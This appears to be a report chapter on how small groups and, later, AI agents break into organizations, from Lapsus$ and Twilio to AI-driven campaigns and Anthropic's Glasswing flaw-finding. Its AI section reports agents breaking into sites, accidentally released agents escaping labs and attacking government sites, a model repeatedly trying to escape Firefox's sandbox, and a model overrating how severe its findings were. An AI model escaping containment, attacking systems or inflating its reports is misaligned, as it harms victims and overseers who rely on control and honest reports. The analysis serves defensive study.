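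Some of the best counts of total attempts, including failed ones, come from North Korean job fraud, in which operatives use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies. The operatives usually want the salary, but those who are hired also get a working login.

After a suspected operative applied for a job at the security company Nisos, the company worked with law enforcement and uncovered a cell of up to 22 people (Nisos, 2026). The cell sent at least 166,893 applications, took part in more than 21,645 interviews and received at least 76 job offers, or about one offer per 2,200 applications and per 285 interviews. Most of these failures are weak evidence that security measures worked, since honest applicants get rejected too. Each operative also received about 3.5 offers in less than a year, a reasonable result for a job seeker.

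*Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports that another security company, Material Security, counted 2,429 suspected false identities that contacted the organizations it monitors over one year. Of these, 1,100 reached an interview or a later stage, and 27, about one in 90 of the total, reached onboarding. Onboarding includes offer letters and background checks, so some of the 27 may never have received a login.

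The risk looks higher from a single employer's point of view. In the latest 30 days of Material's data, 232 identities contacted 99 organizations, and at least one identity reached onboarding at four of them, or about one in 25. These figures exclude impostors whom Material did not suspect.

ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* (2025) reports that Amazon had stopped that many suspected North Korean operatives since April 2024, but that one impostor got in as a contractor. Amazon noticed a delay of more than 110 milliseconds in the contractor's keystrokes, which suggested that the person typing was outside the United States. These figures don't give the impostors' success rate, because Amazon can't count those it hasn't found. DiMolfetta's *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* (2026) gives a later total, but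 the increase could reflect better detection as well as more applicants.

Reports can also give the number of successes without the number of attempts. The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) reports that more than 70 American companies were affected by the schemes US prosecutors had acted against. Readers can't tell from this figure how many companies turned the same people away.

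### How often people fall for phishing

Field studies of phishing give a better count of attempts, because the researchers send the fake messages themselves. In a year-long test at one organization, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) found that at least 35.5% of employees fell for at least one message. The rate per message must have been much lower. If each employee had received 12 equally convincing messages, for example, a rate of 3.6% per message would have produced the same total.

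Training that gave employees immediate feedback when they fell for a phishing message reduced susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. But during hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce and accounted for about 25% of the successful phishing, so they fell for messages at at least three times the rate of their colleagues.

The type of training may matter as well. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment with 355 students and staff at a university. Of those taught to pause and think about a message, 7.5% responded to the fake phishing, compared with 13.4% of those taught more rules for spotting phishing.

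These studies count unsafe actions by employees, many of which do no harm. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, run by the British government's technology department (DSIT), 19% of businesses reported a negative outcome following a breach or attack. The median perceived cost of the most disruptive incident was £0. According to a summary for firms in Northern Ireland, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 69% of large businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 43% of all businesses. The survey includes firms that never made the news, but it counts a phishing email as an attack even if nobody answered it, and it can't count intrusions that the firms missed.

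An application, a false identity, an employer's month and a phishing email are not comparable attempts, so combining these figures into one success rate for small attackers would be meaningless. The figures do support the conclusion that most attempts fail, and that attackers can tolerate this when each attempt takes few resources.

### What the resilient organizations had in common

The Board gives no success rate for Lapsus$ and similar groups, but it describes which organizations resisted them. Those that used an app or a physical token for the second login check, or that quickly detected suspicious account activity, were "especially resilient". Those with several mature layers of defence repelled the attacks completely or recovered quickly.

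An authenticator app does not depend on the employee's phone number, so attackers cannot defeat it by taking over the number, but they can still phish its codes. The Board found that having employees match a number shown on the login screen was an improvement for some organizations.

Rehearsed response plans limited the damage after intruders got in. Some organizations had set up a separate communication channel in advance, so when intruders took over the response team's usual chat program, the team could keep talking without being overheard. But only 25% of British businesses have a formal incident response plan, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*.

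The Board also agreed with several of the experts it consulted that expensive security products could not replace basic measures, such as installing patches and setting up login checks properly.

It is hard to tell how much each measure contributed, because the Board does not say how many organizations had each defence or how many of those the attackers breached anyway. A company that gives its staff tokens and rehearses its response probably also does many other things well, and those may have helped stop the attacks.

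Lapsus$'s failed attempt on phone accounts linked to the FBI and the Defense Department shows the effect of a single defence more clearly. The group had used the same kind of access to move other people's numbers, but these accounts had extra protection. The evidence is screenshots that the attackers shared with each other, and they had little reason to invent a failure. The Board does not describe the protection, so it is unclear whether phone companies could have offered it to everyone.

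### Twilio and Cloudflare in the summer of 2022

The closest thing to a natural experiment began in July 2022, when employees of Twilio and Cloudflare received similar text messages linking to fake copies of their companies' Okta login pages. Twilio sells tools that companies use to send texts and login codes, and Cloudflare sells services that protect websites and company networks. The same people were probably behind both attacks, because information from the attackers' server indicated that they were targeting Twilio as well as Cloudflare.

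At Cloudflare, the phishing texts reached at least 76 employees in less than a minute, some of them on their private phones. The attackers had registered the phishing page's web address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to have caught it. The page immediately sent the attackers any passwords and one-time codes entered on it.

Cloudflare required every employee to use a physical security key, rather than a code, to log in to every application. The attackers tried the passwords they had collected but could not log in without the keys.

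By contrast, Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) describes how some employees entered their credentials, which the attackers used to reach internal tools and customer data. Twilio learned of the intrusion on 4 August and saw the last unauthorized activity on 9 August.

| | Twilio | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages | Hundreds, to current and former employees | To at least 76 employees, and some family members |
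| Employees who gave away credentials | "Some" | Three |
| Security keys | For all employees only after the attack | Required for every application |
| What the attackers reached | Internal tools and some customer data | No systems |
| Customers affected | 209 of more than 270,000, plus 93 of about 75 million users of its login app Authy | None |

Twilio had also had a warning. It concluded that the same attackers had probably phoned an employee on 29 June, obtained that person's credentials and viewed some customers' contact details. The company ended their access within 12 hours, but a few weeks later they texted its staff.

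The breach spread to companies that relied on Twilio. Okta used Twilio to send some of its customers' login codes, and Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* reports that Twilio told it the attackers had accessed data relevant to Okta. Signal's *Twilio Incident* reports that 1,900 users of its messaging app were potentially affected. The attackers searched for three of those users' numbers, and one of the three reported that someone had re-registered their account. A company that texted login codes through Twilio could therefore be exposed even if none of its own employees made a mistake.

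### How much of the difference the keys explain

Neither company chose its login method at random, so other differences could have contributed. The attackers may have put more effort into Twilio, which received more messages over a longer period. Cloudflare also had other defences and sells some of them, so it has a commercial interest in crediting them.

Cloudflare's logs also provide evidence for the keys that doesn't depend on comparing the two companies. They showed login attempts in which the password was correct but the check for the key failed. The attackers had already deceived the employees by then, but the keys stopped the attackers from logging in.

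Better training does not explain the result either, since employees at both companies fell for the messages. At Cloudflare, three out of 76 employees did, or about 4%. If each of 76 employees independently has a 4% chance of giving away a password, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. Halving the rate, which is roughly what the year-long training achieved, would only reduce that chance to about 78%. Because Cloudflare used security keys, the three employees' mistakes did not let the attackers in.

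Without the security keys, Cloudflare's quick response might not have been enough, because an attacker with a valid login code can log in within seconds. Employees reported the messages within a minute, and by 22:52 UTC, two minutes after the first reports, the security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake site. The team warned all staff by 22:58. It had been suspending compromised accounts as it found them, and it reset the stolen passwords at 23:37.

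Cloudflare's staff also helped by reporting suspicious activity. The company encourages such reports, even though more than 90% turn out to be harmless, and it did not punish the three employees who had typed in their passwords. Employees who expect punishment might delay reporting a mistake.

### Where attackers go when the login holds

Cloudflare reported in 2022 that neither it nor Google had seen a successful phishing attack since introducing security keys. If both companies could reliably detect such attacks, this is strong evidence that the keys prevent phishing, but it comes only from Cloudflare and doesn't cover other kinds of break-in.

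There is little comparable evidence from 2025 and 2026, but criminals still found enough accounts without security keys to make phishing worthwhile. In September 2025, Cloudflare (2025) described how it and Microsoft had disrupted RaccoonO365, which sold phishing as a service to people who wanted Microsoft 365 logins.

The 2022 attackers had already prepared a way around the login. After collecting a password and code, their fake page started downloading a program that would let them control the employee's computer remotely. An intruder who controls a computer where the employee has already logged in may not need the security key, as the attack on Okta's contractor showed. No Cloudflare employee reached the download step. The company says its security software would have blocked the program, but the attack did not test this.

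Attackers can also get around the key with *device-code phishing*. ITPro reports that a surge in these attacks has led to takeovers of Microsoft 365 accounts. Televisions and other devices without a proper keyboard often let users log in by entering a short code on a web page from a phone or computer. An attacker can start such a login on their own device and persuade an employee to enter the code. The employee visits the genuine site, so the security key works normally, but the attacker's device gets access to the account.

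The Salesforce thefts worked in a similar way. Employees logged in properly, then connected the attackers' program to their company's data. Other callers got a help desk to reset a login or registered their own device. A security key is even less of an obstacle for a North Korean operative who gets hired, because the employer may send one with the laptop.

Security keys therefore removed one weakness and left attackers several other ways in. Where a company requires a key for every login and allows no weaker fallback, attackers can no longer log in using only stolen passwords, relayed codes, repeated prompts or hijacked phone numbers. The table compares this change with two others.

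| Design change | What it stops | What attackers can try instead |
|---|---|---|
| Security key for every login | Logins with stolen passwords and codes | The help desk, a logged-in computer, or access that the employee approves on the genuine site |
| Extra protection on a phone account | Moving the number with the phone company's usual tools | Phishing the code, or choosing a number without the protection |
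| Narrow permissions for each account | Copying most of the company's data from an ordinary account | Finding an administrator's account |

Pushing attackers towards other methods can still help a lot if those methods take more work. Sending 76 texts took less than a minute, whereas the cell that Nisos investigated needed about 285 interviews for each job offer, or more than 140 hours if each interview lasted half an hour. But the telephone campaigns of 2026 show that some alternatives still take little effort, since a caller who fails with one employee can phone the next.

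Narrow permissions, like those that limited the intruder at Okta, help against all these methods. Material checked the files at the four companies where a suspected impostor had recently reached onboarding. At one, employees had shared sensitive files with almost nobody. At another, 68% of about 400,000 files containing Social Security numbers were open to every account in the company or to anyone with a link. A new hire there could have read them on the first day using a valid login and security key.

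## What the intruders gained and whether the victims recovered

In most of the intrusions described so far, the intruders got roughly what they wanted but didn't keep their access. For example, an impostor who copies thousands of files on his first day at work may have everything he came for, but his employer can cancel his login the next morning. The table compares the main intrusions by entry, objective and lasting control, and adds an attack on Brazil's health ministry.

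| Victim | Did the intruders get in? | Did they reach their objective? | Did they keep control against the owner's response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's health ministry, 2021 | Yes | Yes, if they wanted to do damage: they deleted 50 terabytes of data | No sign of it |
| Okta, 2022 | Yes, through a contractor's computer | Hardly: they viewed two customers' accounts | No |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Yes | Partly: they copied data, but Nvidia refused their demand | No |
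| Microsoft, 2022 | Yes | Partly: Microsoft cut the download short | No |
| Cloudflare, 2022 | No | No | No |
| Bybit, 2025 | Yes, through a supplier | Yes: about $1.5 billion | Only of the wallet they emptied |
| Binance, 2026 | Yes | Yes: about $6.3 billion, though others later froze nearly half | Of one wallet, for just under four hours |

The thieves who robbed Bybit and Binance succeeded without lasting control of either exchange.

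The last column shows very good results for the defenders, but mostly against intruders who didn't try to stay. Lapsus$ usually moved on quickly to its next target, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that only some of the groups it studied set up ways to keep their access. These cases therefore rarely tested whether a small group could keep control of a system that its owner wanted back.

Some attackers tried to weaken the owner's response by listening in on victims' crisis calls and targeting security workers. According to the Board, they published the workers' personal details, recruited others to hijack the workers' online accounts and made false emergency calls that sent armed police to their homes. This endangered the workers, but a company can give the work to someone the attackers haven't identified, and it can switch off the network the attackers are using.

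### Why Lapsus$ earned so little

Lapsus$ stole a lot of valuable source code but seems to have made little money from it. The FBI told the Board that it did not know of Lapsus$ selling any stolen data and had found no evidence that anyone had paid a ransom. It did not rule out that some victims had paid without telling the FBI. Other experts said they had seen Lapsus$ extort organizations, some of which paid.

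These accounts are compatible because some victims hire a private firm to deal with a break-in and never report it to the government. A security company could therefore know about payments that the FBI does not. A few victims probably paid quietly, but nobody the Board interviewed could establish how much.

The demands were badly organized. One company received several demands with different amounts and deadlines while the attackers were already auctioning its source code. Another attacker asked a phone company for $4 million by text message. A media company found a ransom note on its website that did not name a sum. Executives at one technology company ignored the emailed demands, and nothing further happened.

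When Nvidia refused to remove the cryptocurrency mining limit from its products, the attackers offered to sell a way around it for $1 million and a share of the proceeds. It is unclear whether anyone bought it. The intruders at a gaming company wanted at least $10,000 for the source code of a well-known game. By comparison, Lapsus$ had offered phone-company insiders $20,000 for a week's help.

Stolen source code is hard to turn into money. A competitor that used it openly would risk a lawsuit, and the victim still has the original and the staff who understand it. A victim who pays a ransom gets only a promise, since the thief can keep a copy. Lapsus$ also gave away much of what it took, which left it with little to threaten the victim with. A stolen AI model could be worth more to a thief, who might be able to run it without the company's staff.

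But money may not have been the main goal. Lapsus$ said it wanted only profit, while researchers told the Board that fame, amusement and politics were also plausible motives. If the group wanted to embarrass Microsoft and Samsung, it succeeded by publishing their code.

Scattered Spider seems to have earned far more. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) describes an American indictment alleging that members of the group took part in 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms. That would average a little under $1 million per intrusion, although some victims presumably paid nothing and others much more.

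The hackers took some of the money from people outside the companies they had broken into. Tyler Buchanan, a Scottish member of Scattered Spider, admitted using information stolen from companies to find individuals who owned cryptocurrency and get into their accounts. According to *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme* (Martin, 2026), the scheme took more than $11.6 million from people in the United States. A company that lost only some contact details might therefore judge the breach to be minor, even though those details were what the attackers needed.

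### Damage and disruption

Victims can lose much more than the attackers gain. Martin reports that the September 2023 attack on MGM Resorts paralysed parts of Las Vegas for days and cost the company an estimated $100 million. That is nearly as much as the $115 million in ransoms that Scattered Spider allegedly collected from all its victims over more than three years.

Lapsus$ also destroyed data and disrupted services. In December 2021, attackers disabled the website of Brazil's health ministry and several of its internal systems, including those that issued digital vaccination certificates. The Board lists the deletion of Brazil's entire COVID-19 vaccination database among the results. Its list combines press reports and victims' disclosures with the attackers' own claims, so the extent of the loss is less certain than the disruption. In other attacks, intruders deleted large numbers of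 virtual machines (computers that exist as software in a cloud service), along with their storage and settings.

In most cases the damage came before the organization knew about the attack, so detecting it could help with repair but not prevent the harm.

The response can also be disruptive. Organizations sometimes had to shut systems down to get the intruders out, and some did not know which systems they could safely turn off. Uber disabled the tools that the intruder had reached or might have reached, and blocked changes to its source code. When it restored the tools, it made employees log in again. Other victims reset every password in the company or replaced the keys to many internal services. An intruder with one login can force a company of thousands to take steps like these, because the company can't be sure what else the intruder has reached.

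### How outsiders froze nearly half of the Binance money

TRM Labs reported on 30 October, the day after the theft, that stablecoin issuers and the Arbitrum Security Council had frozen nearly $2.7 billion. A *stablecoin* is a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The program that runs it often lets the issuer block an address, after which the network rejects any transfer from that address, even one with a valid signature. The Arbitrum Security Council has emergency powers over Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum.

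Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them, so the thieves had an incentive to exchange freezable assets for them. The FBI saw them convert the stolen assets mainly into ether, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). On 30 October, the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze.

A US Secret Service official said that the agency had identified and frozen stolen funds within minutes of the theft. If so, it did this while Binance was still trying to regain control of its wallet.

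The total rose slowly after the first day. By 23 November, the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That is about 46% of the $6.34 billion stolen, which fits an official's earlier statement that the government had halted "about half" of the theft. Of the remaining $3.4 billion or so, the thieves probably kept at least $2.4 billion and possibly all of it, depending on what happened to the other $1 billion. Even $2.4 billion is well above the $1.5 billion taken from Bybit, and $3.4 billion is about 12% of North Korea's annual economic output.

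Freezing stolen money does not return it to the victim. On 12 November the Justice Department (2026) announced that courts had authorized it to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the Binance money. Eleven days later it began a forfeiture action for over $1.1 billion, which asks a court to take legal ownership away from the thieves so that the money can go back to Binance. Binance got back $28 million at the beginning of December, about 2% of the amount frozen. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) called this the first major recovery.

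Stablecoins are an exception to the rule that nobody can stop a validly signed transfer, because their issuers can freeze them. The thieves had defeated Binance's controls but had no access to the issuers' systems and could not have prevented a freeze. This was defence in depth that Binance had not built and did not control. It worked only for some of the assets, and only because other companies were willing to help.

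### How Binance replaced its customers' assets

Binance's customers did not have to wait for any of this. The company set aside more than $6.34 billion of its own money and bought replacement coins on the open market and in private deals. Binance (2026) announced on 31 October, two days after the theft, that it had replaced 90% of the stolen assets, up from about 80% in its previous update. It had fully replaced bitcoin, ether and eight other major coins. The rest were tokens with few sellers, which take longer to buy in large amounts.

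The share of the loss replenished was 95% the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Says It Replenished 95% of Its Estimated $6.3 Billion Loss* (2026). Another report gives 98% for 31 October, which doesn't match the company's own statement for that day. On 12 November, two weeks after the theft, Binance said it had covered all its losses, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says all asset losses from N. Korea-linked cyberattack covered* (2026).

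Binance kept withdrawals closed while it bought the first replacements. This was unpleasant for customers but probably helped the company survive. Suppose an exchange owes its customers $10 billion and has $8 billion left after a theft. If it stays open, the first customers to withdraw get all their money back and the last get nothing. Everyone then has a reason to withdraw immediately, even those who would otherwise have stayed. An exchange that closes withdrawals, finds the missing $2 billion and then reopens can avoid this.

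Binance also published a new *proof of reserves*, a cryptographic calculation that lets customers check that the exchange holds at least as much of a coin as it owes them. This is better evidence that the money is there than the assurance from its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, quoted in *Binance says it’s in ‘very strong’ health after record $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). But it shows only what the exchange held at one moment, and would not by itself reveal whether the company had borrowed money to buy the coins.

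Binance paid for the replacements out of its corporate treasury, part of an insurance fund for futures trading, and part of SAFU, its emergency fund for such losses. On 3 December SAFU was half full, with about $500 million, according to *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026). A full fund would therefore hold about $1 billion, or 16% of what the thieves took. Binance could repay its customers because it was very rich, but it would be in a weaker position if it were robbed again soon.

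### When a loss becomes fatal

A company can survive a complete failure of its security if it can pay for the damage and rebuild what it lost. Otherwise, the attack may put it out of business long after the intruder has left.

Suppose an intruder gets an administrator's login at Tarn Instruments, the invented pump maker, and deletes the systems that run its factories. Tarn loses $5 million each day the factories are stopped, and its $200 million in cash and credit would cover 40 days of losses. If Tarn keeps a recent copy of everything under a separate login, its staff might restart production in a week. Tarn would then lose $35 million but stay in business.

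If the same administrator's login also gives access to the backups, the intruder can delete those too. Rebuilding the systems from paper records and employees' memories might take three months, and Tarn would run out of money less than halfway through. The intruder needs no more skill in the second case than in the first, and may have spent only an afternoon inside the network. Even if Tarn's sixty specialists removed the intruder that evening, the company would still fail.

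A weak attacker can sometimes destroy a stronger organization without controlling it. This is the more promising route for a challenger because it avoids the need for control, the hardest of the three levels of success. But it works only against a victim with a single point of failure and limited reserves. Binance had enough reserves to survive. Forethought expects a dominant institution to keep copies worldwide, which would make it much harder to destroy.

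Companies are also easier to destroy than some other targets because they depend on people who are free to leave. An exchange can fail because its customers withdraw their money, even if its computers still work. A government that can compel obedience, or an AI that runs its own supply of power and equipment, would not depend on people's trust in the same way.

### Arrests, guilty pleas and a safe haven

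A victim's response continues after the intruder loses access. In March 2022, the City of London Police announced the arrest of seven people in connection with Lapsus$, and about a week later it charged two juveniles. It arrested a 17-year-old in September, and Brazilian police arrested another suspected member in October. One victim used its existing contact with its local FBI office to pass information to a foreign police force, which led to an arrest.

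The arrests did not stop the group at once. Lapsus$ became quieter after March, but the attacks on Uber and Rockstar came in September, and a member on bail carried out the Rockstar attack. The Board saw no sign of activity under the Lapsus$ name after that month. It could not prove that the arrests were the reason, and members may have joined other groups. It also heard that some young hackers expect light punishment and carry on even after the police have identified them.

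Courts have since given members of Scattered Spider heavier sentences. Buchanan pleaded guilty in April 2026 over text-message phishing in the summer of 2022, according to Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider*. Prosecutors said he and four others had targeted companies including Twilio, whose breach that summer is described above. In November a US court sentenced Buchanan to six years in prison.

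Thalha Jubair, 20, and Owen Flowers, 18, pleaded guilty in Britain in June over an August 2024 attack that crippled Transport for London. Flowers also admitted conspiring to hack two American healthcare providers. Both went to prison in July (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks*). That month the United States announced the extradition of another teenager accused of hacking with Scattered Spider (Muncaster, 2026, *Alleged Scattered Spider Member Extradited to US*).

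British police also arrested four people aged 17 to 20 in July 2025 over the attacks on the retailers Marks and Spencer, Harrods and the Co-op, according to Krebs (2025) in *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*.

The police work more slowly than the intruders. More than four years passed between Buchanan's text messages and his sentence, and nearly two between the attack on Transport for London and the guilty pleas, which is enough time for attackers to commit many more crimes. Still, imprisoning an attacker does more than changing a password, which closes only one way in. Imprisonment especially hurts small groups because they have few members to lose.

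North Korea's hackers work for their government and run no such risk at home. The Board names North Korea, Russia, China and Iran among the countries that have traditionally been safe havens for cybercriminals.

American investigators can still reach whatever the hackers keep or use abroad. When the Justice Department announced the Binance seizures, it also said it had taken over cloud servers used in FaceStealer, a North Korean scheme that has stolen more than $400 million in 18 months by deceiving people with fake video calls. In October, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people over the fake remote workers described earlier. Investigators made two arrests, seized about 187 devices and acted against more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas. At these sites, helpers keep employers' laptops running so that workers abroad can log in to them.

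These measures make the operations more expensive, but they leave the hackers free to try again. If the attribution of the Binance theft is right, their government also has at least $2 billion more to spend.

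## How AI is changing attack and defence

AI agents have made intrusion attempts very cheap, which benefits attackers who can keep trying. An *agent* is an AI model that can use tools to run programs, read the results and decide what to do next without waiting for a person. In late September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used a group of agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, giving them instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Within about three weeks, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at sites belonging to more than 100 companies, according to a Reuters investigation that Claims Journal reprinted as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

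### Break-ins at about $50 each

The hacker ran the agents with Cairn, an open-source program, and accidentally left it open to the internet. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found it and watched. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, or about $50 for each successful break-in and about $4 for each site the agents tried. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours.

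Because Fagerland could see the failures too, this campaign provides a rough success rate of about one in twelve, which can't be calculated from most lists of breaches. That rate was plenty for a hacker who didn't care which sites the agents got into, but it is weak evidence of the odds against one chosen target.

Some of the victims were large companies, though the agents didn't necessarily get past their main defences. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the agents had reached a separate site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a site that an outside supplier ran for it. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that the intruders had seen sensitive information. The campaign is good evidence that the agents could break in, but only weak evidence that they could do more, because Reuters could not establish how much data they took.

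One of the break-ins was still impressive. The agents found no weakness in a big company's public application, so they searched digital records for other systems connected with it. They found a control panel, noticed a subtle flaw in how it processed data and, after hours of trial and error, got the server to run their commands. The intruders at Okta and Binance also went around the strongest part of the defence, but people had to find those routes.

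Other small attackers had similar success in 2026. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that researchers recovered from a compromised server. The attacker often gave vague instructions and left the agent to find possible flaws and write the code to exploit them. Claims Journal also mentions a series of break-ins at 25 companies, in which agents helped steal at least 600,000 credit card records. Agents that major AI companies released by accident have also escaped computer labs and broken into government websites without any criminal directing them.

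People still do important parts of the work in some campaigns. Unit 42 studied an attacker whose DeepSeek agent chose targets, looked for attack tools and started attacks by itself. The confirmed damage came from the part the attacker did by hand.

### What agents do after a failure

An AI agent's persistence may matter more than its price. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a break-in at an internet provider that Microsoft's analysts examined. The intruder was searching subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, and planted hidden access programs on three more servers within 13 minutes. When those servers could not connect directly to the outside, the intruder found a machine with different connections and built a relay through it within minutes.

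Microsoft linked the operation to CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool for security testing, but could not tell how the human and the AI had divided the work. Most of the techniques were familiar. The intruder stood out by changing accounts, tools or routes after each failure and using the result to choose the next step.

This resembles Lohn's intruder who learned from failure and had a far better chance of success than one who had to start over. Agents that each try something different are also less likely than copies of a single attack program to all fail.

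### The Swiss cases and the incident database

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced its first confirmed attacks with AI agents on 24 November 2026. Swiss NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026) reported that the agents had compromised the victims' systems in every case known at the time. Two days later, the agency's director, Florian Schütz, said there had been five attacks, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targets were critical infrastructure operators, such as electricity or water suppliers. The attackers breached two of these three without causing major disruption.

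Four out of five does not imply a success rate of 80%, because the victims came forward voluntarily and a company that blocks an attack may never learn that an agent was behind it. The numbers are also small. The Swiss agency received 200 mandatory reports of attacks on critical infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with three known attacks by agents in November.

The database *AI Hacking Incidents* is the largest public list of reported attacks in which the attackers used AI or credibly may have. By 17 November 2026 it held 289 attacks since January 2023.

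| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI reportedly did attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | Not given separately |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

AI use is confirmed in 146 cases, and the evidence for it is strong in another 110 and thin in 33. AI ran the attack on its own in only 25. The database carries a warning that these are counts of published reports, so they reflect what people noticed and wrote up. Companies that start looking for agents will find more of them, and newspapers have become much more interested in the subject. The list also includes scams with cloned voices and faked video calls, many of which involved no break-in.

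The share of cases in which AI carried out attack tasks rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. Greater press interest could explain part of this rise, because an attack by AI agents is more newsworthy than a criminal using a chatbot to polish an email. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

### Mostly unlocked doors

The British agency found that the attacks exploited old weaknesses, such as passwords left in published code and systems with default logins or no login at all. TrendAI, a security company, reached the same conclusion about three operations against organizations in Japan. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), TrendAI judged that AI had given the attackers a bigger workforce, "but the work still consists of looking for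 unlocked doors". One operation divided its work among 44 AI agents and probed at least 19 organizations. In another, the intruder got into a map server that still had its default login.

None of these cases clearly shows agents on their own beating a strong defence. The Swiss operators and the internet provider may have been well defended, but nobody has published enough to tell. Binance was a hard target. Its attackers used one of its internal AI tools, but they also spent months deceiving its engineers.

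The agents do make poorly secured systems more dangerous. When each attempt costs $4, it is worth checking the forgotten support site of a company that no skilled hacker would have spent a day on. Tarn Instruments, the invented pump maker, may have an old site for a product it no longer sells, with a password that nobody has changed since 2014. Until recently, Tarn could survive this neglect because few people would look there.

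### What AI found in Firefox

Defenders can use the same models to search their own software, and Firefox is the best-documented case. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. According to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

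Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws the model found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Including flaws from other sources, Mozilla fixed 423 in April, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. One of the flaws had been in the code for 20 years.

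Earlier AI tools produced many plausible but false reports, and checking them wasted engineers' time. Mozilla's newer system prompts an AI model to find a flaw in a particular file and then build a test that triggers it. The system runs the test, so the model can discard a guess that doesn't work. Mozilla runs many of these searches in parallel and removes duplicates, but engineers still have to assess and fix each flaw. More than 100 people contributed code to this effort.

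An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, even if one of them is rated high, because the browser runs each website in a *sandbox*, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. Mozilla rates a flaw by how it makes the program crash and normally doesn't build a working attack to check.

Mozilla's logs also showed the model repeatedly trying to escape the sandbox by altering basic objects that the more privileged part of the browser relied on. Human researchers had escaped this way before. Mozilla had responded by changing the design so that nobody could alter those objects, rather than fixing each case, and this change stopped the model's attempts too. This is some of the clearest evidence that a strong AI attacker can fail against a well-designed barrier, though it comes from the company that built the barrier.

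### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. About 50 organizations took part at first. In their first month, they and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would join.

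Anthropic also searched for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and many companies use. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. The table shows the status of the serious flaws as of 22 May.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported them | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| People confirmed them as real and serious | 1,094 |
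| Anthropic had told the project's maintainers | 530, some of them unchecked |
| The maintainers had fixed them | 75 |

Fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Customers of Anthropic's security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

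Few repairs were to be expected in May, when many of the reports were only weeks old, but progress was still slow when the project was nearly five months old. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings of all severities, of which roughly 2,500 had reached maintainers. Anthropic's public list showed 202 of these as fixed, while its dashboard showed 421. Those counts are 8% and 17% of the reported flaws, and less than 2% of all findings.

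Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that the model exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic won't release the details and disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The Firefox results don't depend on Anthropic's ratings, however, because Mozilla assessed and fixed those flaws itself.

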